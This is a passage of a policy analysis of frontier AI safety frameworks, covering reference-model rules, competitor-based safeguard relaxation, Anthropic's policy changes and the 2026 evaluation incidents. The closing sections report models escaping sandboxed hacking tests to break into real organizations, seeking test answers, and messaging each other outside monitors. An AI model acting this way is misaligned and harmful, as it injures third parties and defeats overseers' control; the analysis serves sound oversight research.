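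A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new tests show that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The follower then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. That is a long time in this industry, and the follower's model could stay on sale throughout without outside evaluation, even though the risk assessment it relied on no longer holds.

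Other parts of the Code should prompt a faster response in serious cases. A developer has to update its report within a reasonable time if the case for its model has materially weakened, and one of the listed reasons is a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model". This term covers reference models and any other model that seems materially similar based on the public or private information available, even if the follower hasn't seen its parameters.

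Under the Code, therefore, a leader's favourable assessment of a closed model can't normally excuse a follower from outside testing, but an accident with that model can oblige the follower to reassess its own model. This seems right, because a follower that trusts a mistaken reassurance may release something dangerous, whereas one that takes an irrelevant accident seriously only wastes some staff time.

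The Code also allows a much looser comparison. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, even if nobody has assessed the open-weight model or judged it safe. Presumably this is because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

### An example with two reference models

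Suppose a follower wants to sell a new model in Europe through its own filtered interface. It considers two reference models, a leader's closed model and another company's open-weight model. The developers of both reference models have completed the Code's full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent their reports to the AI Office. The follower has run four 200-question tests on its own model and the open-weight model, and the leader has published its model's results on the same tests. All the scores are invented.

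| Test (% correct) | Follower's model | Leader's closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 68 | 90 | 75 |
| Programming | 55 | 84 | 63 |
| Biology laboratory work | 39 | 71 | 52 |
| Finding software flaws | 35 | 66 | 31 |

The leader's model would almost certainly not qualify as a reference under the Code, although it looks like the safer choice because it beats the follower's by at least 22 points on every test. The follower has neither the model's parameters nor the details of its architecture, and it can't tell how far the leader's favourable verdict depended on filters it has never seen.

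The follower can download and examine the open-weight model. The follower's own model scores 13 points lower on biology. With 200 questions per test, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap between the two scores) is about 5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The follower's model also scores lower on both general tests. If the open-weight model comes with enough documentation for a full assessment, and the follower knows of no other difference that matters, this comparison should be acceptable under the Code for biological risk.

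Hacking is a harder case because the follower's model is 4 points ahead at finding software flaws. That gap is within the range of chance, but the Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, so the uncertainty counts against the follower. It should hire outside evaluators to assess the risk of cyberattacks. Because the model doesn't qualify for every risk, the follower must also keep updating its report every six months if the model is among the most capable it sells. It would be unwise to claim the security exemption, since its model isn't clearly inferior to the open-weight one.

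The Code accepts a gap of 13 points in biology but rejects one of 32. The smaller gap is better evidence because it is measured against an open-weight model. Anyone who properly assesses such a model has to assume that some users will remove its safeguards, so a finding of acceptable risk depends a good deal on what the model can do, and the follower can rely on that finding. The finding for the closed model may depend more on the leader's filters.

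### Frameworks outside the leading group

Besides relying on the Code, a follower might write permission to test less into its own safety framework. The twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include those of G42 in Abu Dhabi, Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada, and Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA in the United States. METR organizes the comparison around nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and the timing of tests. Reliance on a competitor's assessment isn't one of them, so it probably isn't standard practice, but a comparison of common elements could easily miss a clause that only one or two companies use.

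The passages METR quotes mostly describe a company's own tests. Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold. Microsoft uses a "deeper capability assessment" to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. G42, which developed its framework with METR and the nonprofit SaferAI, promises in its summary to evaluate models throughout their life, with no exception for dangers that a competitor has already assessed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the policies in more detail, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each and giving quotations and reasons for every score.

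| Developer | Published framework | Capability thresholds | Rules on when to test | Signed the EU's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | No | Not listed |
| Mistral | None found | – | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None found | – | – | Not listed |

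The table combines METR's findings from December 2025 with the European Commission's list of signatories. The findings on Chinese developers date from November 2025. For Cohere and NVIDIA, a clause that reduced testing would make little difference, because METR found no rules in their frameworks on how often to test.

Several followers had no public framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six organizations that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but had not yet published a framework: Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited five companies with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, and all five were American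 or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Companies without a framework may rely on leaders' assessments, test thoroughly in private or do neither, and outsiders have no published framework to hold them to.

Mistral signed the Code, so it could have a framework that the public has never seen. Signatories must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere have also signed, so they can use the Code's reference-model rules even if their published frameworks don't mention those rules.

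Clauses of this kind may become more common as developers rewrite their frameworks to fit the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what they could look like. Its imaginary developer gives outside evaluators access to its most capable models unless a model "qualifies as similarly safe or safer", and promises strong security only for models that are not inferior to an open-weight one. METR says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. These clauses reduce testing and security work because of what another model can do, which raises different questions from loosening safeguards because rivals are careless.

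### How far the comparison can be trusted

Even a follower that satisfies the rules can reach the wrong conclusion. METR concedes in its template that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". For example, OpenAI found that its o1-mini model could help experts plan the production or use of known biological threats, which was enough for a medium risk rating. Yet in the scores METR lists in the template, o1-mini got only 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while GPT-4o got 39.0%. A developer looking only at that test would have thought o1-mini much the weaker model and might not have worried about it.

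Using more benchmarks, as both METR and the Code require, makes this mistake less likely, but a model with a small lead on a general test can still have a large lead on a test of dangerous capabilities. According to the same template, o1 beat GPT-4o by about 6 percentage points on MMLU (91.8% to 85.7%) and by 13 points on BioLP-Bench (33% to 20%). A follower that dismissed a few extra points on MMLU as a "minor increase" could overlook a substantial gain in biology, so the tests specific to each risk deserve most of the weight.

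Testing methods can also make a follower's model look weaker than it is. One of METR's reference scores for biology, 73.1% for o1-preview, comes from asking the model each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. A follower that asked its own model each question only once would probably get a lower score and could mistake the difference in method for a difference in ability. Leaders tend to have more staff and computing power for improving a model's scores, so this error will usually strengthen the follower's case for less testing. The follower can easily avoid it when the reference model is open-weight, by testing both models in the same way. With a closed model, it has to rely on the leader having described its method fully.

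Differences in safeguards can outweigh differences in ability. Suppose a leader's model can help with 60% of attempts at some dangerous task, and its filters stop 95% of those, so about 3% of attempts succeed. A follower's model can help with only 30%, but its filters stop only half of those, so 15% succeed, five times as many as with the stronger model. The Code addresses this by covering safeguards, but it covers only *known* differences. A developer that hasn't looked closely at the reference model won't know of many, which is another reason to insist on visibility into that model.

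Specialized training weakens the link between general and dangerous ability more directly. A modest model trained on large amounts of biological data may do poorly at mathematics and history but still give expert help with a pathogen. METR's template therefore ends the exemption as soon as a company gives a model specialized training on chemical or biological data. It has no matching condition for hacking, so a small model trained heavily on attack code would lose its exemption only if the chosen hacking test detected the improvement.

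If a follower publishes its model's weights, anyone can also train the model further after release, on whatever data they like, and the follower's comparison will no longer describe the model in use. METR's template addresses this once full testing begins. To show that a model can't do a dangerous task, the company has to try to make it do the task in the ways a malicious person with the weights might, including by training it to attempt harmful tasks.

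## Can a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering one's own?

A developer can also treat a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own. In 2025, several leading companies reserved the option to relax or skip safeguards if an equally capable model was already available with weaker ones. The argument has some force for misuse by determined people, who can take a refused request to the other model. It is much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, and it requires a company to judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside.

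Under these clauses, the least careful developer shapes what the others do, whereas the most advanced developer does so when followers defer to a leader. A follower that catches up with the leader and releases its model without filters could give the leader grounds to relax its own filters.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and *absolute risk* is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate. Nobody has a good estimate of the absolute probability of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. But testers can often tell whether a model helps people more than the tools they already have.

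How much risk a new model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four baselines that developers could use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time with the tools of 2023, 20% of the time with a competitor's current model, and 22% of the time with a new model. The new model raises their success rate by 17 percentage points over the 2023 baseline, but by only 2 over the competitor's model.

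A baseline fixed at one date gives a stable standard, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that it could handicap a careful company if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the industry avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows without any one of them exceeding a threshold. A company can also combine the two approaches. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but could take competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require.

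Other industries often compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulation, for example, includes the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But it is unusual to use a competitor's poor record as a reason to do less. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest precedent they offer is from biology, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

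### What the frameworks allowed in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer | Version | How another company's model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
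| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a model with High or Critical capability and lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It could count other public models' abilities and safeguards when judging how much risk a release would add |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model met the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" |
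| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered a model's "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looked for "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed for weaker safeguards on a model that had already reached a capability threshold. The wording from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon applies earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous at all. Because they judge danger relative to what is already available, a model that only matches it might never count as dangerous, and the company would have no safeguards to lower. Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search, so it may not have had competitors' models in mind.

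If Meta's test is read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would count as critical, because each company could argue that the catastrophe would have happened without its own model. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

All six companies adopted this kind of language between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it required Anthropic to consult the government first. In October 2024 the company extended the exception to any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind first included such a clause in the second versions of their frameworks. They may have copied Anthropic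 or just had the same worry, and the dates are consistent with either.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September, but the September version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still allows some comparisons with other models. When deciding whether to deploy a model that could help people do serious harm, the company may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. It may also judge the security of a model's weights adequate if that security matches the security of similar models. For models that could speed up AI research, the framework keeps the security comparison but doesn't list a comparison with other models among the considerations for deployment. This distinction is sensible because a competitor's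 weakly safeguarded model reduces the added harm from misuse more than it reduces the added harm from an AI system that acts on its own.

### The companies' case

Safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them, because anyone the first model refuses can get an answer from the second. OpenAI argued in its framework that a careless competitor would "limit the degree" to which OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic argued that lowering its own safeguards in that situation would increase risk only slightly.

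Safeguards also take money and staff time, and a company that spends more on them than its competitors may fall behind. This reason appears in none of the six frameworks, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters. They point out that strong safety standards can also pay for themselves by attracting customers and staff, preparing a company for later regulation and protecting its reputation after an accident.

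OpenAI's clause required it to "rigorously confirm" that the other developer had such a model without comparable safeguards, and to conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it was. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to reduce that risk. According to the Forum, Anthropic also promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer.

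These are real constraints. A company that follows OpenAI's rule can lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful developer, but not to the same level. Disclosure would also give critics a chance to object. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough to give it a lot of discretion.

### What a developer would have to establish

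Williams and colleagues break the claim into three steps. The company has to determine that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would carry out these steps.

Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. A competitor would have to judge this with less information, perhaps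 from a press release that exaggerates what the model can do.

A company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous should assume that it is and add safeguards. But when it isn't sure about a competitor's model, it should assume the model is *less* capable, because overestimating it creates a false excuse to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation encourages this caution, but competitive pressure encourages companies to overestimate a rival's model.

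Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two developers can also reach similar results with different techniques, so a missing filter doesn't prove that a model is less safe. Public descriptions can be misleading too. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company described it in a risk report that August. Until then, a competitor relying on public descriptions would presumably have thought the filters were more complete than they were. That mistake would not have justified relaxing the competitor's own safeguards, but a competitor could just as easily overlook a safeguard that does exist.

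Open-weight models are the main exception. A developer can test one for a dangerous ability and check how easily its safeguards can be removed, which completes the first two steps fairly well without the other company's help. For closed models, the developer would need something like the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, and a careless competitor has little reason to agree to such tests.

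Even perfect knowledge of the other model wouldn't settle the effect on total risk. For deliberate misuse, the companies' argument depends on three assumptions:

- Malicious users know that the other model will help them. In fact they may try only the best-known models, and never learn that a more obscure one would do what they want.
- They can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but an open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill.
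- Having two lax models is no better than having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

If four in ten would-be attackers never find the model with weaker safeguards, a popular model's safeguards still stop those four. The companies' argument for lowering their own safeguards is therefore strongest for skilled, persistent attackers, who will look for the model with the weakest safeguards and can run it.

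The argument fails more clearly for harms that depend on how many people use a model, such as bad health advice or conversations that worsen a mental illness. In an invented example, a lax model has 100 million users and causes 1 unit of harm per million users, or 100 units. A careful model has 900 million users and causes 0.1 units per million, or 90 units, which brings the total to 190. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, its model causes 900 units and the total rises to 1,000, more than five times as much. Both models then cause the same harm per user, but the second has nine times as many users.

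Staying slightly more protective than the competitor would hardly help. At 0.9 units per million, the careful model would cause 810 units, for a total of 910. Of OpenAI's conditions, the limit on overall risk is the one that would prevent this outcome.

The example is a better argument against routinely comparing safeguards with rivals' than against OpenAI's clause, which covers only certain categories of severe danger, such as biological weapons, and not everyday health advice. But severe harms can also grow as more people use a model. If a popular model starts helping with cyberattacks, some people who would never have searched for a model with weaker safeguards may attempt an attack.

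Risks from models acting on their own are also likely to add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. The risk could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or amplified each other's behaviour. A competitor's failure to contain its model is therefore a poor reason for a developer to contain its own less carefully.

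So the case for relaxing safeguards is fairly narrow. It is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, testing confirms that it has the same dangerous ability, and the main concern is skilled attackers who would find that model anyway. The EU's code of practice accepts a similar argument about securing model weights.

### How small reductions add up

Several companies could each make a defensible decision and together produce a level of risk that none of them would have accepted at the start. Suppose five developers take turns, each accepting 5% more risk than the developer before it. After fifteen turns, three per developer, risk is 1.05<sup>15</sup>, or about 2.08, times its original level.

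The developers would notice this early if they measured against a fixed baseline. If they had agreed never to exceed the original level by more than 10%, the second 5% increase would have broken the limit, because 1.05 × 1.05 is 1.1025. With a moving baseline, each step measures as only a 5% increase.

OpenAI's rule would block this sequence, because each developer would have to stay stricter than the one it compared itself with. Thresholds that measure a model against what is already available are more vulnerable to a gradual increase in risk. Each new model can be slightly more capable than the last public one, add only a little "uplift", and then become part of the baseline for the next. Risk seems more likely to grow this way, because no developer has to remove a safeguard.

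Clauses that let developers lower existing safeguards carry a greater risk of a sudden drop in protection across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how one developer that abandons a norm could lead many others to relax at the same time. Staying more protective than that developer would not prevent the drop, because the others' safeguards could still fall to just above its level. If the lax model is open-weight, its developer can't recall it even if it changes its mind, so the lower baseline could last.

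Companies that relax their safeguards may also face lawsuits. A developer that recognized a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A competitor's carelessness would not necessarily be a defence either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could claim that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Meta's test of whether a scenario would occur without its particular model resembles the mines' defence.

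### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions of its policy, the company had promised to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

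In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but its own doubts made it harder to persuade others to act.
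- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead to collective action. Governments had moved slowly, and US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The post cites a report from RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

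The third reason can't justify the change by itself, because the old policy called for Anthropic to pause if it couldn't build a required safeguard. The difficulty is a reason to drop that commitment only if pausing alone would do more harm than good. Anthropic argued that it could, because if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether that is right depends on how competitors respond to a pause, which formal models of racing address.

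Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it wasn't responding to a particular careless competitor. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The 2025 version of the old commitment already let the company lower its requirements, but only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since February, Anthropic has not had to meet that condition to continue.

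Anthropic has kept some commitments that don't depend on competitors. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The policy no longer contains the old clause on lowering required safeguards.

Other commitments now depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models or are close to having them can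 make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can make the argument too. Separately, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

These commitments let careful competitors raise Anthropic's standards, which the 2025 clause did not do. They don't cover cases where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, because one such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. The pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest in those cases. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

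Anthropic has also set rules for using marginal risk to justify a decision. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This would at least let outsiders see the reasoning. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The blogger thezvi, reviewing the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but found several of its arguments for low risk unconvincing.

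Critics of the February change worried about its effect on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic gives this worry some support by crediting its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Competitors that followed its lead then could also follow it in dropping commitments.

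## What did other developers do after OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found that its models had broken into three other organizations. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, and Google confirmed one in September. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's warning, but Meta and Google seem to have learned of their incidents from a testing firm that all four companies used.

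### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. It reported on July 16 that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had entered its systems, but it didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the breach to its model on July 20, after one of its security alerts.

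OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that the models had been taking a test of hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped an environment designed to keep them off the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and shared preliminary findings partly to show others what models could now do.

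Rivals had better reasons to believe this warning than most such warnings. A company gains little by claiming that its own models attacked someone, and Hugging Face had separate evidence of the break-in. The statement was partly marketing, since OpenAI also used it to invite security teams to apply for access to its hacking-capable models. But a rival that distrusted OpenAI's motives could still wonder whether its own tests had gone wrong in the same way.

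### Anthropic's review

Anthropic started investigating on Thursday, July 23. It soon found records suggesting that Claude had reached the internet during tests, and it stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

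All three incidents happened because Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models then attacked real organizations as if they were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before it disclosed the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

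The review covered 141,006 runs, where a run is one attempt by a model at one test. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. Their rarity helps explain why nobody had noticed them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

These figures were incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs its search had missed. In a longer assessment published in September, it put the total at seven runs. By then it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no further cases as severe as these four.

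Anthropic's review is the clearest evidence that one developer's warning made another look for a danger. Outsiders can usually only compare dates, but Anthropic wrote in July that it had begun the review in response to OpenAI's incident, and repeated this a month later. It searched specifically for what OpenAI had described, which was models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. The relevant records had existed for months, and even Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, which left open which company's model was to blame, had not led Anthropic to start this search.

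Anthropic had little reason to invent this explanation, because it leads people to ask why the company hadn't looked sooner. US Representative Greg Casar asked that in two letters. In the second, dated September 2, Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to the first suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity in the tests before July 23.

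Anthropic came closest to answering in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post published two days before that letter. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring, but admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside firms. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

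That admission mostly supports Casar, as does the fourth incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months and which Anthropic missed even when it was looking. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents would probably have stayed hidden considerably longer, since Irregular says it acted after working with a customer on the issue. Irregular or one of the victims might still have discovered the problem eventually.

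### How Meta and Google learned of their incidents

Irregular tested models for several leading developers, and the same fault affected more than one of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it timed to follow its customers' own statements, traces their disclosures to that fault, which a customer first made public on July 30, the same date as Anthropic's post. Irregular found that the break-ins happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

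According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on July 27, so the news seems to have passed from one Irregular customer to the others, including OpenAI, within days. The news site ComplexDiscovery notes that on August 4 OpenAI reported a separate incident in Irregular's tests. OpenAI was already reviewing its own models' activity, but its July disclosure had probably led Anthropic to alert Irregular, which then told OpenAI about this other incident.

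| Incident | How the developer learned of it | When it learned | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Its own security alert | July 19–20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Apparently from Irregular | Late July | August 4 |
| Meta | Apparently from Irregular | Late July | August 5 |
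| Google | From Irregular | Late July | September 18 |

Meta acknowledged its incident about a week after Irregular's notice, on August 5 according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits The Information with breaking the story, so Meta may have been confirming a press report. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement very brief and vague. Meta doesn't appear to have published the retrospective, so there is no public date for the end of its review.

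Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google made no public statement about it until about seven weeks after Irregular alerted it. Senjo M R (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, reports that the alert came in late July and that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal sent it questions. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also dates the alert to the end of July. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), says Irregular told Google in May, which would make the delay about four months, but this conflicts with the other reports and with Irregular's own account of when it investigated.

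Neither Google nor Meta has described a search like Anthropic's or said how long it spent examining what Irregular sent. Anthropic had encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and both companies may have done so. But the public evidence shows only that a supplier gave them bad news and they later confirmed it, so they are much weaker examples than Anthropic of a developer responding to a rival's warning.

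The four companies' incidents in Irregular's tests also shouldn't be counted as four separate discoveries about AI. Constantin points out that they reflect one supplier's badly configured test environment, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models. The models still had to choose to attack real targets, though, so the supplier's mistake can't be the whole explanation.

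All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its agreement to share information about dangers. But Anthropic says OpenAI's public statement first prompted its review, and Google heard from a supplier. The Forum may also have passed on details privately.

### Developers that made no public statement

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't appear to have announced whether they searched their own records after July 21. Mistral and the main Chinese developers aren't among the four companies that Constantin lists, but that list covers only developers with incidents in Irregular's tests. It is no evidence of whether the others looked.

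A company that has made no statement may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched. Google, for example, had known about three break-ins for weeks, but until September 18 it looked to outsiders like a company with nothing to report.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence on followers, since Anthropic and Google are leaders and Meta is the only one of the three that could plausibly count as a follower. Developers several months behind may have assumed that their models couldn't do anything similar, but that would have been risky. Irregular described the main target as poorly protected and easy for most frontier models to exploit. OpenAI also warned in August that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have abilities comparable to those shown in the Hugging Face incident.

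### How useful OpenAI's warning was

OpenAI was slow to understand the Hugging Face incident but disclosed it quickly once it had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's security alert to July 19, two days before its public statement. By then, OpenAI's models had been running commands on Hugging Face's computers since July 11. Hugging Face had already detected the intruder, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI got in touch.

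The first signs appeared in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw models reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. A related security problem came up on July 5, but the people handling it didn't realize what the messages meant, and testing resumed a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. It had monitors that could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these tests.

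The delay mattered to rivals as well as to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognized the problem and warned others in late May, Anthropic might have checked its tests then. That would have been too late to prevent its January and April incidents, but Casar's letter refers to another in June, which the check might have prevented.

The July 21 statement also gave few details. It described models escaping from a test and attacking another company, which was enough for Anthropic to know what to look for. It didn't mention that models in separate tests had been passing messages to one another and pooling their discoveries. OpenAI researchers described this on August 5, according to Osmonbekov. A rival relying on the first statement would have known to check for internet access, but might not have thought to check for cooperation between models. Anthropic's July post describes a search for internet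 access and doesn't mention cooperation. By September, Anthropic could report that Claude hadn't tried to coordinate with other agents in any of its four incidents.

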